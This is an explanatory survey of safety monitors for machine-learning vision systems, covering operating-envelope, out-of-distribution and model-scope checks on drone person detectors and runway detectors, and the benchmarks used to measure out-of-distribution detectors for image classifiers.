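The team made twelve flights in October 2022 at a DLR test centre near Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. All the flights followed the same waypoints, but height, speed, camera angle and the mannequins' positions varied. On six flights, the team deliberately broke at least one of the detector's limits, for example by flying at 80 m or at 15 m/s, but it did not plan for any flight to exceed the aircraft's own limits.

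The camera recorded 6,993 pictures. The researchers picked 587 at random and labelled the 684 objects in them by hand. They measured recall, the share of the labelled objects that the detector found, and precision, the share of its boxes that were right.

| Pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the detector's limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Over all the flights, the detector therefore missed about 335 of the 684 objects. The large improvement from removing the outliers is the paper's strongest evidence for simple range checks. The effect is large partly because half of the test flights were deliberately outside the limits. In normal use, with fewer outliers, the monitor would improve the results less.

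The flights cannot confirm the exact limits. No planned height was between 40 and 80 m, so the detector might begin to fail well before 50 m or still work at 70 m. Similarly, no planned speed was between 5 and 15 m/s. Two flights were at exactly 20 m, where a small altitude error determines whether a picture counts as inside the limits.

Even inside the limits, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues point out that a drone can hover and examine the same place many times. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in three pictures in a row would be 0.13³, or about 0.2%. But pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so whatever hid a person in the first will probably hide them in the next two. Moving the drone a little between pictures would give better evidence than hovering.

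For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of clear tape over the lens to blur the picture. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera vertical, so it satisfied every rule in the envelope. A sensible envelope would also require a clean lens, but this one did not, so the blurred pictures were novelties for it.

The edges value clearly separated the blurred pictures from the others. It was at most 0.01 for the blurred pictures and at least 0.1 for the rest. The other three properties hardly differed, because blur mostly rearranges grey values between neighbouring pixels. The monitor could detect this novelty because it received a signal that the envelope left out. Three layers of tape are an extreme case, though, and a thin film of dew might give an edges value between 0.01 and 0.1.

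### Conditions that no sensor measures

Torens, Gupta and colleagues mention cloudiness and urban surroundings as limits that are easy to write but hard to check. One remedy is to define such a limit in terms of quantities that instruments can measure. For example, rain could count as light if the droplet size and the rain rate are both below set values. Another remedy is to get weather data from outside the aircraft, though a station several kilometres away may miss a local shower.

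A substitute can also be too crude. Torens and Gupta (2025) give operating between 10 am and 2 pm as an example of an explicit limit. A clock can check this limit, but it can't detect a thunderstorm that darkens the sky at noon. If daylight matters because it affects the picture, the brightness check measures the relevant condition more directly.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the machine-learning component cannot be used safely if no sensor can determine a parameter. A less strict solution is to make a person responsible for checking it, as when a pilot confirms good weather before take-off, but the developers should then write down who checks and how often.

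The same problem arises when a sensor fails in flight. A rule that runs only when a new reading arrives will never fire after the readings stop, so the monitor needs another rule that treats missing data as a violation. A sensor that keeps sending its last good value is worse, because it produces inliers, which this rule cannot detect.

### Rejecting a picture or ending the flight

The detector and the two monitors run side by side and send their results to a software component called the safety switch. The switch treats the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if the envelope rules are satisfied and the picture passes the image check. The system then draws the boxes and the monitors' results on the video and sends it to an operator on the ground.

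The researchers had not connected the monitors to the autopilot, so nothing else happened automatically in the tests. Their design relies on the pilot, who gets a warning light and a count of rejected pictures, overall and for the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the video and can look for people without the detector. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) reports a similar arrangement on a Volocopter test flight, where the monitor sent its results to the remote pilot's ground station. The paper describes automatic responses as a possible next step.

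For a system that lands by itself, Torens and colleagues propose suppressing the detector's output, disabling the automatic landing and handing control to a human pilot. The landing logic must not treat a suppressed output as a sign that the pad is empty. There are no boxes in either case, but a suppressed output gives no information about whether anyone is there. The switch should therefore report one of three states (clear, occupied or unknown) and allow a landing only when the state is clear.

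How strongly the system should react depends on how long the problem lasts and whether the detector is needed at that moment. Rejecting one picture loses only a fifteenth of a second, so the system can wait for the next. If every picture fails for 30 seconds during an approach, the lens may be dirty and the aircraft should divert while it still has enough battery. If the same failure happens during cruise, the flight can continue because the detector isn't needed until the next landing. Leaving the aircraft's own domain, such as by climbing above 100 m, is more serious because the rest of the system is then also outside its design conditions.

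The warning levels leave little time for a handover. A drone climbing at 2 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to rise from 45 to 50 m, which is hardly enough for a pilot to look at the screen and decide.

The designers also have to decide whether the detector can be switched back on after a violation. If it cannot, one gust that tips the camera to 11° disables it for the rest of the flight. If it can be switched back on immediately, a drone hovering near 50 m could turn it on and off several times a second. A common solution is to use two thresholds, so that the detector switches off above 50 m and switches back on only below 45 m.

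The lower limit causes a problem on every flight because a drone must descend below 20 m to land, and the detector's results are not valid there. At a descent rate of 1 m/s, someone would have 20 seconds to walk onto the pad after the last valid picture. The developers could train the detector on pictures from lower heights and extend its envelope, or use another sensor or a pilot for the final descent.

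## Runway detection with three monitors

The drone tests measured how well the person detector worked inside its limits, but not how many of the monitors' rejections were justified. Dario and colleagues measured this for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. They ran three monitors on 2,212 test images and checked whether the detector was right on each.

A vision-based landing system works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. Airliners can already land automatically, but according to *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), the existing equipment is expensive and reduces the number of landings per hour, so it is only practical in bad weather. A camera-based system could help in good weather, especially if airlines begin to fly with a single pilot. In Cappi and colleagues' design, one network draws a box around the runway,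 a second finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a conventional calculation converts the corners into a position. Dario's team tested only the first step, drawing the box.

### The detector and its envelope

The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small network from the same family as the drone's. Its training images come from LARD, a public data set that Ducoffe and colleagues made mostly with Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views of the ground from satellite imagery. The envelope has four conditions:

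1. The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline and the row of stripes at its start.
2. The aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway.
3. The whole runway is visible in the image.
4. It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

The landing cone is a set of ranges for six parameters. The first three describe the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, a spot 300 m beyond the start of the runway, and the other three describe its orientation.

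| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the ground | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) were inside the cone. The likely cause is that Ducoffe's team generated them by adding Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, to the centre of each parameter's range to imitate the variety of real landings. If each of the six parameters were in range 93% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be in range only 65% of the time (0.93⁶). The check covered only the cone, so the share of images that met all four conditions cannot be higher than 64%.

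Dario and colleagues removed the 4,344 outliers. They trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies in both sets.

Many of the removed images might be inside a later version of the envelope. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) redrew the cone because the old one had led to unrealistic landings. At 3 km from the runway, the yaw limit rose from 10° to 24°, so an image taken there at a yaw of 15°, previously an outlier, is now a legitimate input. The lateral limit fell from 4° to 3°. The roll limit now depends on distance, with 30° allowed beyond 4.5 km but only 10° within 2.5 km.

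The new data set also includes airports with several runways, which complicates the labels. The same picture can be inside the envelope for the left runway and outside it for the right one. Even a single runway's location can differ by a few metres between map sources, so the same aircraft position can be inside the cone on one map and outside it on another.

### What each monitor checks

The envelope monitor runs first and compares the six cone parameters with their ranges. In the experiment, the parameter values came from the image generator and were practically exact, but a real aircraft would get them from satellite navigation and motion sensors. In flight, the check would become harder as the aircraft approached the runway, because the vertical limits span 156 m at 3 nautical miles but only 4 m at 0.08 nautical miles, where an altitude error of a few metres could change the result.

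The out-of-distribution monitor, which the DLR team developed for its drone, runs next. It checks an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges against limits taken from the training images.

The out-of-model-scope monitor runs after the detector. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of a model scope. For each box that the detector draws, the monitor takes the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output. During development, the researchers collected these lists for the correct detections in the training images. They sorted the lists into groups and recorded the lowest and highest value of each number in each group. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection if its list does not fit within the limits of any group. For example, if each list had two numbers, and in one group the first ranged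 from 2 to 5 and the second from 0 to 1, the list (4, 0.5) would fit that group but (4, 3) would not.

Dario and colleagues count only inputs inside the envelope as out-of-distribution threats, so that each monitor has its own function. They also allow an out-of-distribution monitor to use the input and other sensor data, but not the network's internal values or outputs. An unusual internal value can result from an unusual picture or from the network's error on an ordinary one, and the value alone is not enough to tell which. Most published out-of-distribution detectors use internal values or outputs, so in this scheme they are out-of-model-scope monitors. Developers should therefore judge them by how many of the model's errors they detect.

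Researchers do not yet agree on what "out of model scope" means. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) apply the term to an image when the network's internal values lack the features the network needs for its task, such as runway edges and threshold markings. They split the internal values of a corner-finding network into 512 components, and a simple classifier that used about 34 of them could tell image crops with a runway from crops without one. Given one crop of each kind, it would score the runway crop higher 96% of the time.

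This task is easier than predicting errors. If the network finds a runway but places a corner ten pixels off, the image can still be in scope by Valentin's definition. But their classifier uses a summary of the whole image, so it gives a score even when the network has found nothing, whereas a monitor that examines only the boxes a detector draws can't give one when the detector misses the runway.

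### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all the test images:

- **Safety gain** is the share on which the detector was wrong and a monitor rejected the image.
- **Residual hazard** is the share on which the detector was wrong and the monitors accepted the image.
- **Availability cost** is the share on which the detector was right and a monitor rejected the image.

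Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the detector's error rate, and safety gain plus availability cost equals the share of images rejected.

An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or draws a box that does not match the true one closely enough. The two boxes match if the area they share is at least 70% of the area they cover together. A box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than about 18% of its width. Some of the errors in this test would count as matches under the more common threshold of 50%.

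The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, or about 447 of 2,212. The reported recall of 0.781 does not fit this figure. Each image contains exactly one runway, so a recall of 0.781 means the detector missed the runway in about 484 images, more than the 447 total errors. The two figures may come from different settings of the detector.

With all three monitors running, the safety gain was 0.097, the residual hazard 0.105 and the availability cost 0.311. In images, that is roughly:

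| | Detector wrong | Detector right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 215 | 688 | 903 |
| Accepted | 232 | 1,077 | 1,309 |
| Total | 447 | 1,765 | 2,212 |

The monitors rejected nearly half of the errors, but also 39% of the images that the detector had handled correctly.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to express the remaining risk. Generalized risk, called residual hazard here, is the share of all images for which the result is both wrong and accepted. Selective risk is the share of accepted results that are wrong. A pilot who has just received an accepted result needs the selective risk, which is 232 of 1,309, or 17.7%. Without a monitor it would have been 20.2%. The residual hazard fell by almost half mainly because the system accepted far fewer results, and those it did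 accept were only slightly more reliable.

The three measures are simplified versions of those that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) defined for whole systems in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. The original safety gain compares the system's outcomes with and without the monitor, so it can be negative, for example if the monitor rejects a drone's only safe landing place. The simplified version can never be negative, because it counts every rejected error as a gain, on the assumption that rejecting an image is always safe.

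A monitor can look much better when judged image by image than when judged over a whole drive. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose monitor triggered an emergency stop when it detected a problem. Judged image by image, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by 0.065. When the researchers counted accidents and driving time, it prevented only half of the accidents. It also reduced availability by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the drive.

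How much the 688 needless rejections matter to a landing aircraft depends largely on whether they are scattered or consecutive. At 70 m/s, an aircraft crosses the cone in about 77 seconds, and losing every third image would hardly matter if the next one were good. But the image statistics depend partly on the landscape around the airport, so the out-of-distribution monitor may reject every image of one approach and none of another.

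### Comparison with random rejection

A monitor that rejects many images will reject some errors by chance. The three monitors together rejected about 41% of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have removed about 182 of the 447 errors, a safety gain of 0.408 × 0.202 = 0.082. The monitors removed 215, a measured gain of 0.097.

The same calculation works for each monitor on its own:

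| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among them | Errors expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 454 | 102 (22%) | 92 |
| Out-of-distribution | 423 | 91 (21%) | 85 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 234 | 88 (38%) | 47 |
| All three | 903 | 215 (24%) | 182 |

If images were rejected at random, the number of errors in either of the first two rows would typically vary by seven or eight, so chance could explain both results. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the third result, because the out-of-model-scope monitor removed nearly as many errors as each of the others while rejecting about half as many images.

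Dario and colleagues cite as evidence that the monitors complement each other that their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their individual gains: it is 76% of the sum, which is 0.127. But three monitors that rejected images at random, each at the same rate as in the test, would come even closer. Their combined gain would be 0.086, or 85% of a sum of 0.101. The gains nearly add up when the monitors mostly reject different images, even if none of them is good at finding errors.

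A better test is how much each monitor adds to the others. After the envelope and out-of-model-scope monitors had filtered the images, the model made errors on 17.6% of those that remained. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor removed about 290 more images, and the model had made errors on about 51 of them. That is also 17.6%, the rate expected from rejecting images at random.

Whether the monitors are worth using depends on c, the harm of accepting an error divided by the harm of rejecting a correct image. The out-of-model-scope monitor alone is worth using if c is above about 1.7, because it rejects 146 correct images to remove 88 errors. Adding the other two is worthwhile only if c is above 4.3. But if c is above 4.6, it is better to switch the detector off, because the images that all three monitors accept include only 4.6 correct ones for every error. In a landing, c is probably far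 higher than 4.6. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and ignores any checks later in the system, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### What an envelope monitor is for

The envelope monitor is meant to keep the system within the conditions where the developers' evidence holds, not to predict errors, so counting errors is a poor way to judge it. Developers measure a detector's error rate on data from inside the envelope, so their evidence does not cover an aircraft outside it. Cappi and colleagues cite ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving that requires designers to make sure a system operates only inside its envelope. If an aircraft is 5° to the side of the runway's centreline, the landing system should not be in use, even if the detector's box is perfect.

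On this view, the envelope monitor's rejections of the 352 correct images were not false alarms. The availability cost of 0.159 is also a poor estimate for real flights. About a fifth of the test images were outside the cone, probably because of the same Gaussian noise that affected the training images. A crew on a stable approach should rarely leave the cone, so the monitor would rarely intervene.

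The error rates are still useful to whoever sets the limits. The detector was wrong on 22% of the test images outside the cone and just under 20% of those inside it, so its performance hardly changes at the boundary. Bougacha and colleagues found something similar in a band just outside their new cone, where at least one parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. A detector trained to find only runways inside the envelope still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this band (57%). When the researchers included the band in training, the detector found 7,808 (95%).

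The cone describes how aircraft should approach a runway, and its limits come largely from aviation standards, not from what a network can recognise. A developer who widened it in response to such results would let the system continue landings that the crew should perhaps abandon, so the decision belongs to the engineers responsible for the whole system.

The out-of-distribution monitor has a similar defence in principle, since evidence from a test set covers only the distribution it came from, but the defence is weak in this experiment. With the researchers' example limits of 1%, the monitor would reject at most 4% of the training images, but it rejected 19% of the test images. The test images show 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data, and the landscape around them probably accounts for much of the difference. A landing system must handle new airports, so many of the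 rejected images were out-of-sample inputs that the detector was supposed to handle.

### Gaussian noise and frosted blur

For a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images in five ways (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise), each at three levels of severity. They left the aircraft's recorded position and orientation unchanged, so the envelope monitor could not react and they tested only the other two. The results of the out-of-distribution monitor for three kinds of damage, with the undamaged images for comparison, were:

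| Damage | Detector's error rate | Images rejected | Errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Gaussian noise, low | 32% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, high | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Frosted blur, low | 27% | 20% | 19% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 16% |
| Frosted blur, high | 41% | 72% | 70% |
| Fog, low | 24% | 40% | 37% |
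| Fog, medium | 26% | 79% | 76% |
| Fog, high | 29% | 95% | 96% |

In every row, the monitor rejects similar shares of errors and images. If it responds at all, it responds to the damage, and it hardly distinguishes the damaged images that the detector gets wrong from those the detector gets right.

With Gaussian noise, the monitor leaves no residual hazard because it rejects practically everything, which amounts to switching the detector off. This is clearly right at the highest noise level, where four out of five results would be wrong, but at the lowest level the detector was still right on about two thirds of the images. The researchers accept losing these correct results because such noise should be rare. A camera that produces this much noise is probably faulty, so the crew should use another landing aid and report the camera for repair.

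Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor rejected no more of the blurred images than of the undamaged ones. It accepted about 723 wrong results out of 2,212 images. This is probably because frosted blur moves pixels short distances to imitate a view through frosted glass. Of the four properties, that mainly affects the edges value, which evidently did not change enough to cross its limits. Defocus blur smooths the edges away, and at medium severity the monitor rejected every image.

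Either kind of damage produces novelties when it is severe enough that a complete envelope would have excluded it. The written envelope has no parameter for camera noise or a clear lens, just as the drone's envelope had none for the tape on its lens. The monitor detected one novelty and missed the other because only the first kind of damage changed one of the four numbers that the monitor calculates.

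The out-of-model-scope monitor did not fill the gap. It rejected 17% of images with medium frosted blur, and errors were no more common among these than among the rest. With the strongest Gaussian noise it did worse than chance, rejecting 46% of the images the detector got right but only 6% of those it got wrong. Missed runways could explain this. If heavy noise usually stops the detector from drawing any box, the monitor has nothing to examine for most of the errors, while every correct detection has a box it can reject.

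Checking the box's position might detect both kinds of error. The envelope monitor already receives the aircraft's position and orientation, and a computer can use these to calculate roughly where the runway should appear in the image. If the detector's box is missing or far from that place, something is wrong, whatever the image looks like. The check would need a sufficiently accurate navigation source, and it would make the camera less independent of that source.

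### Fog as an outlier that only image statistics could flag

The fourth condition of the envelope excludes fog, so every foggy image in the experiment is an outlier. But the envelope monitor received no weather data, and each foggy image came with the same position and orientation as the clear original, so the monitor would have treated the two alike. The out-of-distribution monitor flagged 40% of the images in light fog and 95% in dense fog, because fog changes the image statistics.

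Engineers therefore cannot tell what kind of input an image is from which monitor rejected it. Suppose they sort rejected images by monitor and find the foggy ones under "out-of-distribution". They might conclude that the training set needs more fog and spend months collecting it. That would be a mistake as long as the envelope excludes fog, because the detector is not supposed to be used in those conditions. The envelope monitor needs a weather input instead. Airports measure visibility along their runways, and with this measurement the monitor could reject all the foggy images, including those that the image statistics missed.

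Such a monitor would also reject about 1,677 images in light fog that the detector handled correctly. Even in dense fog, the detector was right on 71% of the images, but that figure is probably too high. The fog was a filter applied to finished images, with no information about distance. Real fog hides distant objects first, so a runway 5 km away would disappear while the ground below the aircraft was still visible.

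The foggy images are outliers, and they are also out of distribution by EASA's definition because the training images contained no fog. Dario and colleagues also call the damaged images in general out-of-distribution data, although by their own narrower definition the foggy ones should count only as envelope violations.

Cappi and colleagues explain that the envelope excludes fog because Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. They did not consider this limitation critical, so they restricted the whole landing system to clear daylight and good weather. This reversed the usual order, in which developers define the envelope first and then collect data to match it. The team later added a flight simulator that can render bad weather, which in their view made the restriction obsolete. Bougacha and colleagues nevertheless kept the restriction, because some of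 their other image sources cannot show bad weather and they wanted to compare all the sources under the same conditions. They plan to add clouds, night scenes and other weather later.

If a future envelope permits light fog, the developers will have to retrain the detector on foggy images and recalculate the out-of-distribution monitor's limits from those images. If they only retrain the detector, the monitor may keep rejecting images that the detector can now handle.

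## Image classifiers tested on data from elsewhere

In the runway experiment, Dario and colleagues had to damage images to get some that clearly differed from the training data. Researchers who study image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, usually do something simpler. They train the network on one public data set, show it pictures from another, and measure how well a score separates the two sets. Because they chose the source of every picture, they know which ones are out of distribution, which nobody knows when a classifier is in operation.

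### What a benchmark measures

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set a pattern that much later work follows. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one of their classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes. They then gave it photographs of scenes from a different collection and calculated a score for every picture. The score should be high for pictures like those in CIFAR-10 and low for the rest.

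Their main measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution picture scores higher than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one. If three in-distribution pictures score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two out-of-distribution pictures score 0.70 and 0.50, the in-distribution picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

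The AUROC requires no threshold and does not depend on how common foreign pictures are. This makes detectors easy to compare, but the AUROC does not reflect the problem described earlier for the stop-sign car, that a flagged picture is much less likely to be foreign when foreign pictures are rare.

### A score from the output

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability. A classifier first computes a raw number z for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

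pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The score is the largest of these probabilities. In a classifier that distinguishes only cats from dogs, a clear picture of a cat might give logits of 2.25 for "cat" and −2.25 for "dog". Their exponentials are 9.49 and 0.11, so the score is 9.49/9.59 = 0.989. A cat half hidden behind a sofa might give logits of 0.15 and −0.15, and so a score of 0.574.

Adding 10 to both logits would not change the softmax score, because the common factor cancels. The score depends only on the differences between the logits of the known classes, and the probabilities of those classes sum to 1, which leaves none for "neither". Abrecht and colleagues call this a "closed world" assumption and warn against reading softmax values as the probability that a result is correct.

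The score still worked surprisingly well. It separated CIFAR-10 from the scene photographs with an AUROC of 0.95. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, it separated digits from random noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The classifier's average confidence on noise was 91%, but real digits usually scored even higher. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when Hendrycks and Gimpel took a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text and tried to detect words from weblogs. Weblogs are much closer to newspapers than noise is to digits.

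They also tested whether the score could separate the classifier's correct results from its errors on ordinary test pictures, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.93. Detecting errors and detecting pictures from elsewhere were thus separate tasks from the start, although the same score was used for both.

### A score from the internal values

The drone's image check used the Mahalanobis distance on four simple properties of a picture. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply it to the values f(x) that a network computes just before its logits. The method has three steps:

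1. Run the training pictures through the network and calculate the average μ_c of the internal values for each class c.
2. Calculate one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the values vary and correlate around those averages.
3. For a new picture, calculate the squared distance D² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) to every class and keep the smallest. The score is −D².

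Suppose the cat-and-dog network has just two internal values, u and v. Cats average (1.5, 0) and dogs (−1.5, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for u and 0.5 for v, and the two values are uncorrelated. The squared distance from the cats is then (u − 1.5)² + v²/0.25. If the values follow bell curves, the best classifier for these two classes has logits of 1.5u and −1.5u, the ones used above. It ignores v because v has the same average for cats and dogs.

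A developer could keep about 95% of ordinary cat and dog pictures by rejecting pictures with a softmax score below 0.64 or a squared distance above 6.

| Picture | u, v | Softmax score | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 1.5, 0 | 0.989 | 0 |
| Cat half hidden by a sofa | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.574 (rejected) | 2.1 |
| Aeroplane | 2.5, 3 | 0.999 | 37 (rejected) |
| Fox | 1.7, 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.1 |

The softmax score rejects the hidden cat, which is in distribution but hard to classify, and accepts the aeroplane, giving it higher confidence than the clear cat. The Mahalanobis score gets both right. Neither score detects that the fox is out of distribution, because the network never had to learn what distinguishes foxes from cats.

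Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the softmax score rejected 32% of the house numbers and the basic Mahalanobis score rejected 55%. The Mahalanobis figure rose to 96% when they also changed each picture slightly in the direction that raised its score and combined the distances from several layers of the network. However, house numbers look very unlike the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so this test did not use inputs that closely resemble the training data.

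### Changes in appearance and changes in content

Researchers call cases like the fox near-OOD and cases like the house numbers far-OOD. They also distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the correct label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, snow on the verge changes the image of a stop sign but not its correct label, and a classifier may still label every snowy stop sign correctly. In a semantic shift, the new data contain classes that the training set lacked, such as electric scooters, which the classifier cannot label correctly because it has no class for them.

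*COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers into one detector, follows the convention that a covariate-shifted picture counts as *in*-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle it. Under EASA's definition, the same picture is out-of-distribution. A supplier who buys a detector based on its AUROC therefore needs to ask which convention the test followed.

Testing for new classes alone is hard because pictures from a different collection usually look different too. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) addressed this by taking new classes from the same large collection as the training classes. It removed confusing pairs, such as violas and violins, which left 31,807 pictures in 637 classes, and compared nine detectors on 13 kinds of network. The newer detectors hardly improved on the softmax score for new classes, and they reacted more strongly to familiar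 classes in an unfamiliar style than to new classes, even when the pictures were about equally far from the training data. Zooming in on a picture of an ostrich did not change the network's answer, but two newer scores dropped by nearly 40% in rank.

In the stop-sign car, such a detector would reject many snowy pictures that the network can handle and accept many pictures of scooters that the network cannot handle.

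Whether an input belongs to a new class or is a new-looking member of a familiar one depends on what the network has learned. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class if the classifier has learned "dog", but to a familiar class if it has in effect learned "animal".

Both shifts can also occur together. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests detectors when known and unknown classes undergo the same change, such as fog covering everything in view. Detectors that relied on the training distribution fell to an AUROC of around 0.5. The numerical example shows how this can happen. If fog adds 3 to v in every picture, the clear cat's squared distance goes from 0 to 36 and the fox's from 0.1 to about 38, so both are far over the limit and the small difference between them is useless. The paper's method looks for the direction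 in the network's internal values that separates known from unknown classes, and updates it as new batches of pictures arrive. It scores each picture by its position along that direction. On the ImageNet test, this raised the AUROC under covariate shift by at least 9 percentage points.

Some changes in appearance do need detecting. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions without ink, then gave it photographs in which someone had drawn on the skin. The patient's records do not mention the ink, so only a check of the image can find it. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the 40 detectors they tested got worse when the added object differed in colour from what the network had learned to examine.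 To check that colour was the cause, they recoloured colour charts in the photographs and tested again.

Their explanation is that a change of colour moves the internal values in directions where the training pictures already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions less weight. In the cat-and-dog example, a move of 3 along v adds 36 to the squared distance, but the same move along u adds only 9. A strange object can therefore look ordinary if it changes the picture in the same way as lighting or skin tone.

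A clinic can more simply write "no ink on the skin" into the envelope and have the photographer check for ink. An inked photograph then becomes an outlier, and detecting it no longer depends on the colour of the pen.

### Model scope and the perfect detector

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin and colleagues objected in 2022 that researchers were measuring the wrong thing. A monitor exists to stop errors, and a picture's origin is only a proxy for whether the network gets it wrong. In symbols, with f(x) for the network's answer and Ω(x) for the correct one, the model scope is the set

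D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and a perfect monitor rejects everything outside it. The scope belongs to one trained network. A second network trained on the same pictures makes different mistakes and has a different scope, while the set of out-of-distribution pictures stays the same.

The paper uses three image collections as training distributions and pairs each with nine out-of-distribution sets. Of these nine sets, three contain new classes, three contain brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three contain adversarial pictures, which are altered slightly to fool the network. Testing two network designs on each pairing gives 54 scenarios. The paper calls pictures from new classes "novelties", a meaning unrelated to a missing envelope parameter.

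The researchers knew each picture's origin, so they could simulate a detector that was never wrong about it and count how many of the network's errors it would catch. Across the scenarios with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and all the errors it missed were on ordinary test pictures. With altered pictures, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly. At one level of brightening, for example, the network was still right on more than 80% of the pictures.

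Even the 93% figure is inflated by the large share of pictures from new classes in the test. If a network has an error rate of 5% on ordinary pictures, then in a test with 10,000 ordinary pictures and 10,000 from new classes, it makes 500 errors on the ordinary pictures and 10,000 on the others. The perfect detector catches the 10,000, which is 95% of all errors. If only 2% of 10,000 pictures come from new classes, the network makes 490 errors on ordinary pictures and 200 on the others, and the same detector catches 29% of all errors.

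Guérin and colleagues also ranked six real monitors by how well they identified foreign pictures and again by how well they identified errors, and the two rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, a relative of the one later used on runway images, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at identifying foreign pictures.

A hypothetical test shows how the ranking of two monitors can reverse. A network classifies 500 ordinary pictures with 50 errors and 500 brightened pictures with 100 errors. Monitor A reacts to brightness, and monitor B reacts to signs that the network is uncertain.

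| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened pictures rejected | 450 of 500 | 140 of 500 |
| Errors rejected | 91 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Correct answers rejected | 369 of 850 | 80 of 850 |

A benchmark that counts foreign pictures would put A far ahead, though B catches more errors and rejects far fewer correct answers.

The paper advises leaving misclassified training pictures out when fitting a monitor, since they are poor examples of safe input. In a simple version of Outside-the-Box, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless rejections.

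Counting errors requires correct labels, and the result applies only to the kinds of picture in the test. A monitor that catches 80% of errors on brightened pictures may catch only 20% on snowy ones. Guérin and colleagues recommend including foreign pictures in such tests, which researchers rarely did, but developers still have to guess which foreign pictures matter.

### The dispute since 2025

Guérin and colleagues questioned whether detecting out-of-distribution inputs is the right goal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors cannot achieve that goal anyway. A softmax score measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, and a distance score measures whether the network's internal values are unusual, but neither measures whether the picture came from a different distribution.

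Researchers trained a network on cats, aeroplanes and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's internal values for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. They also tested 14 networks on ImageNet, using four scores computed from the networks' outputs. At thresholds that kept 95% of in-distribution pictures, the scores accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution pictures on average.

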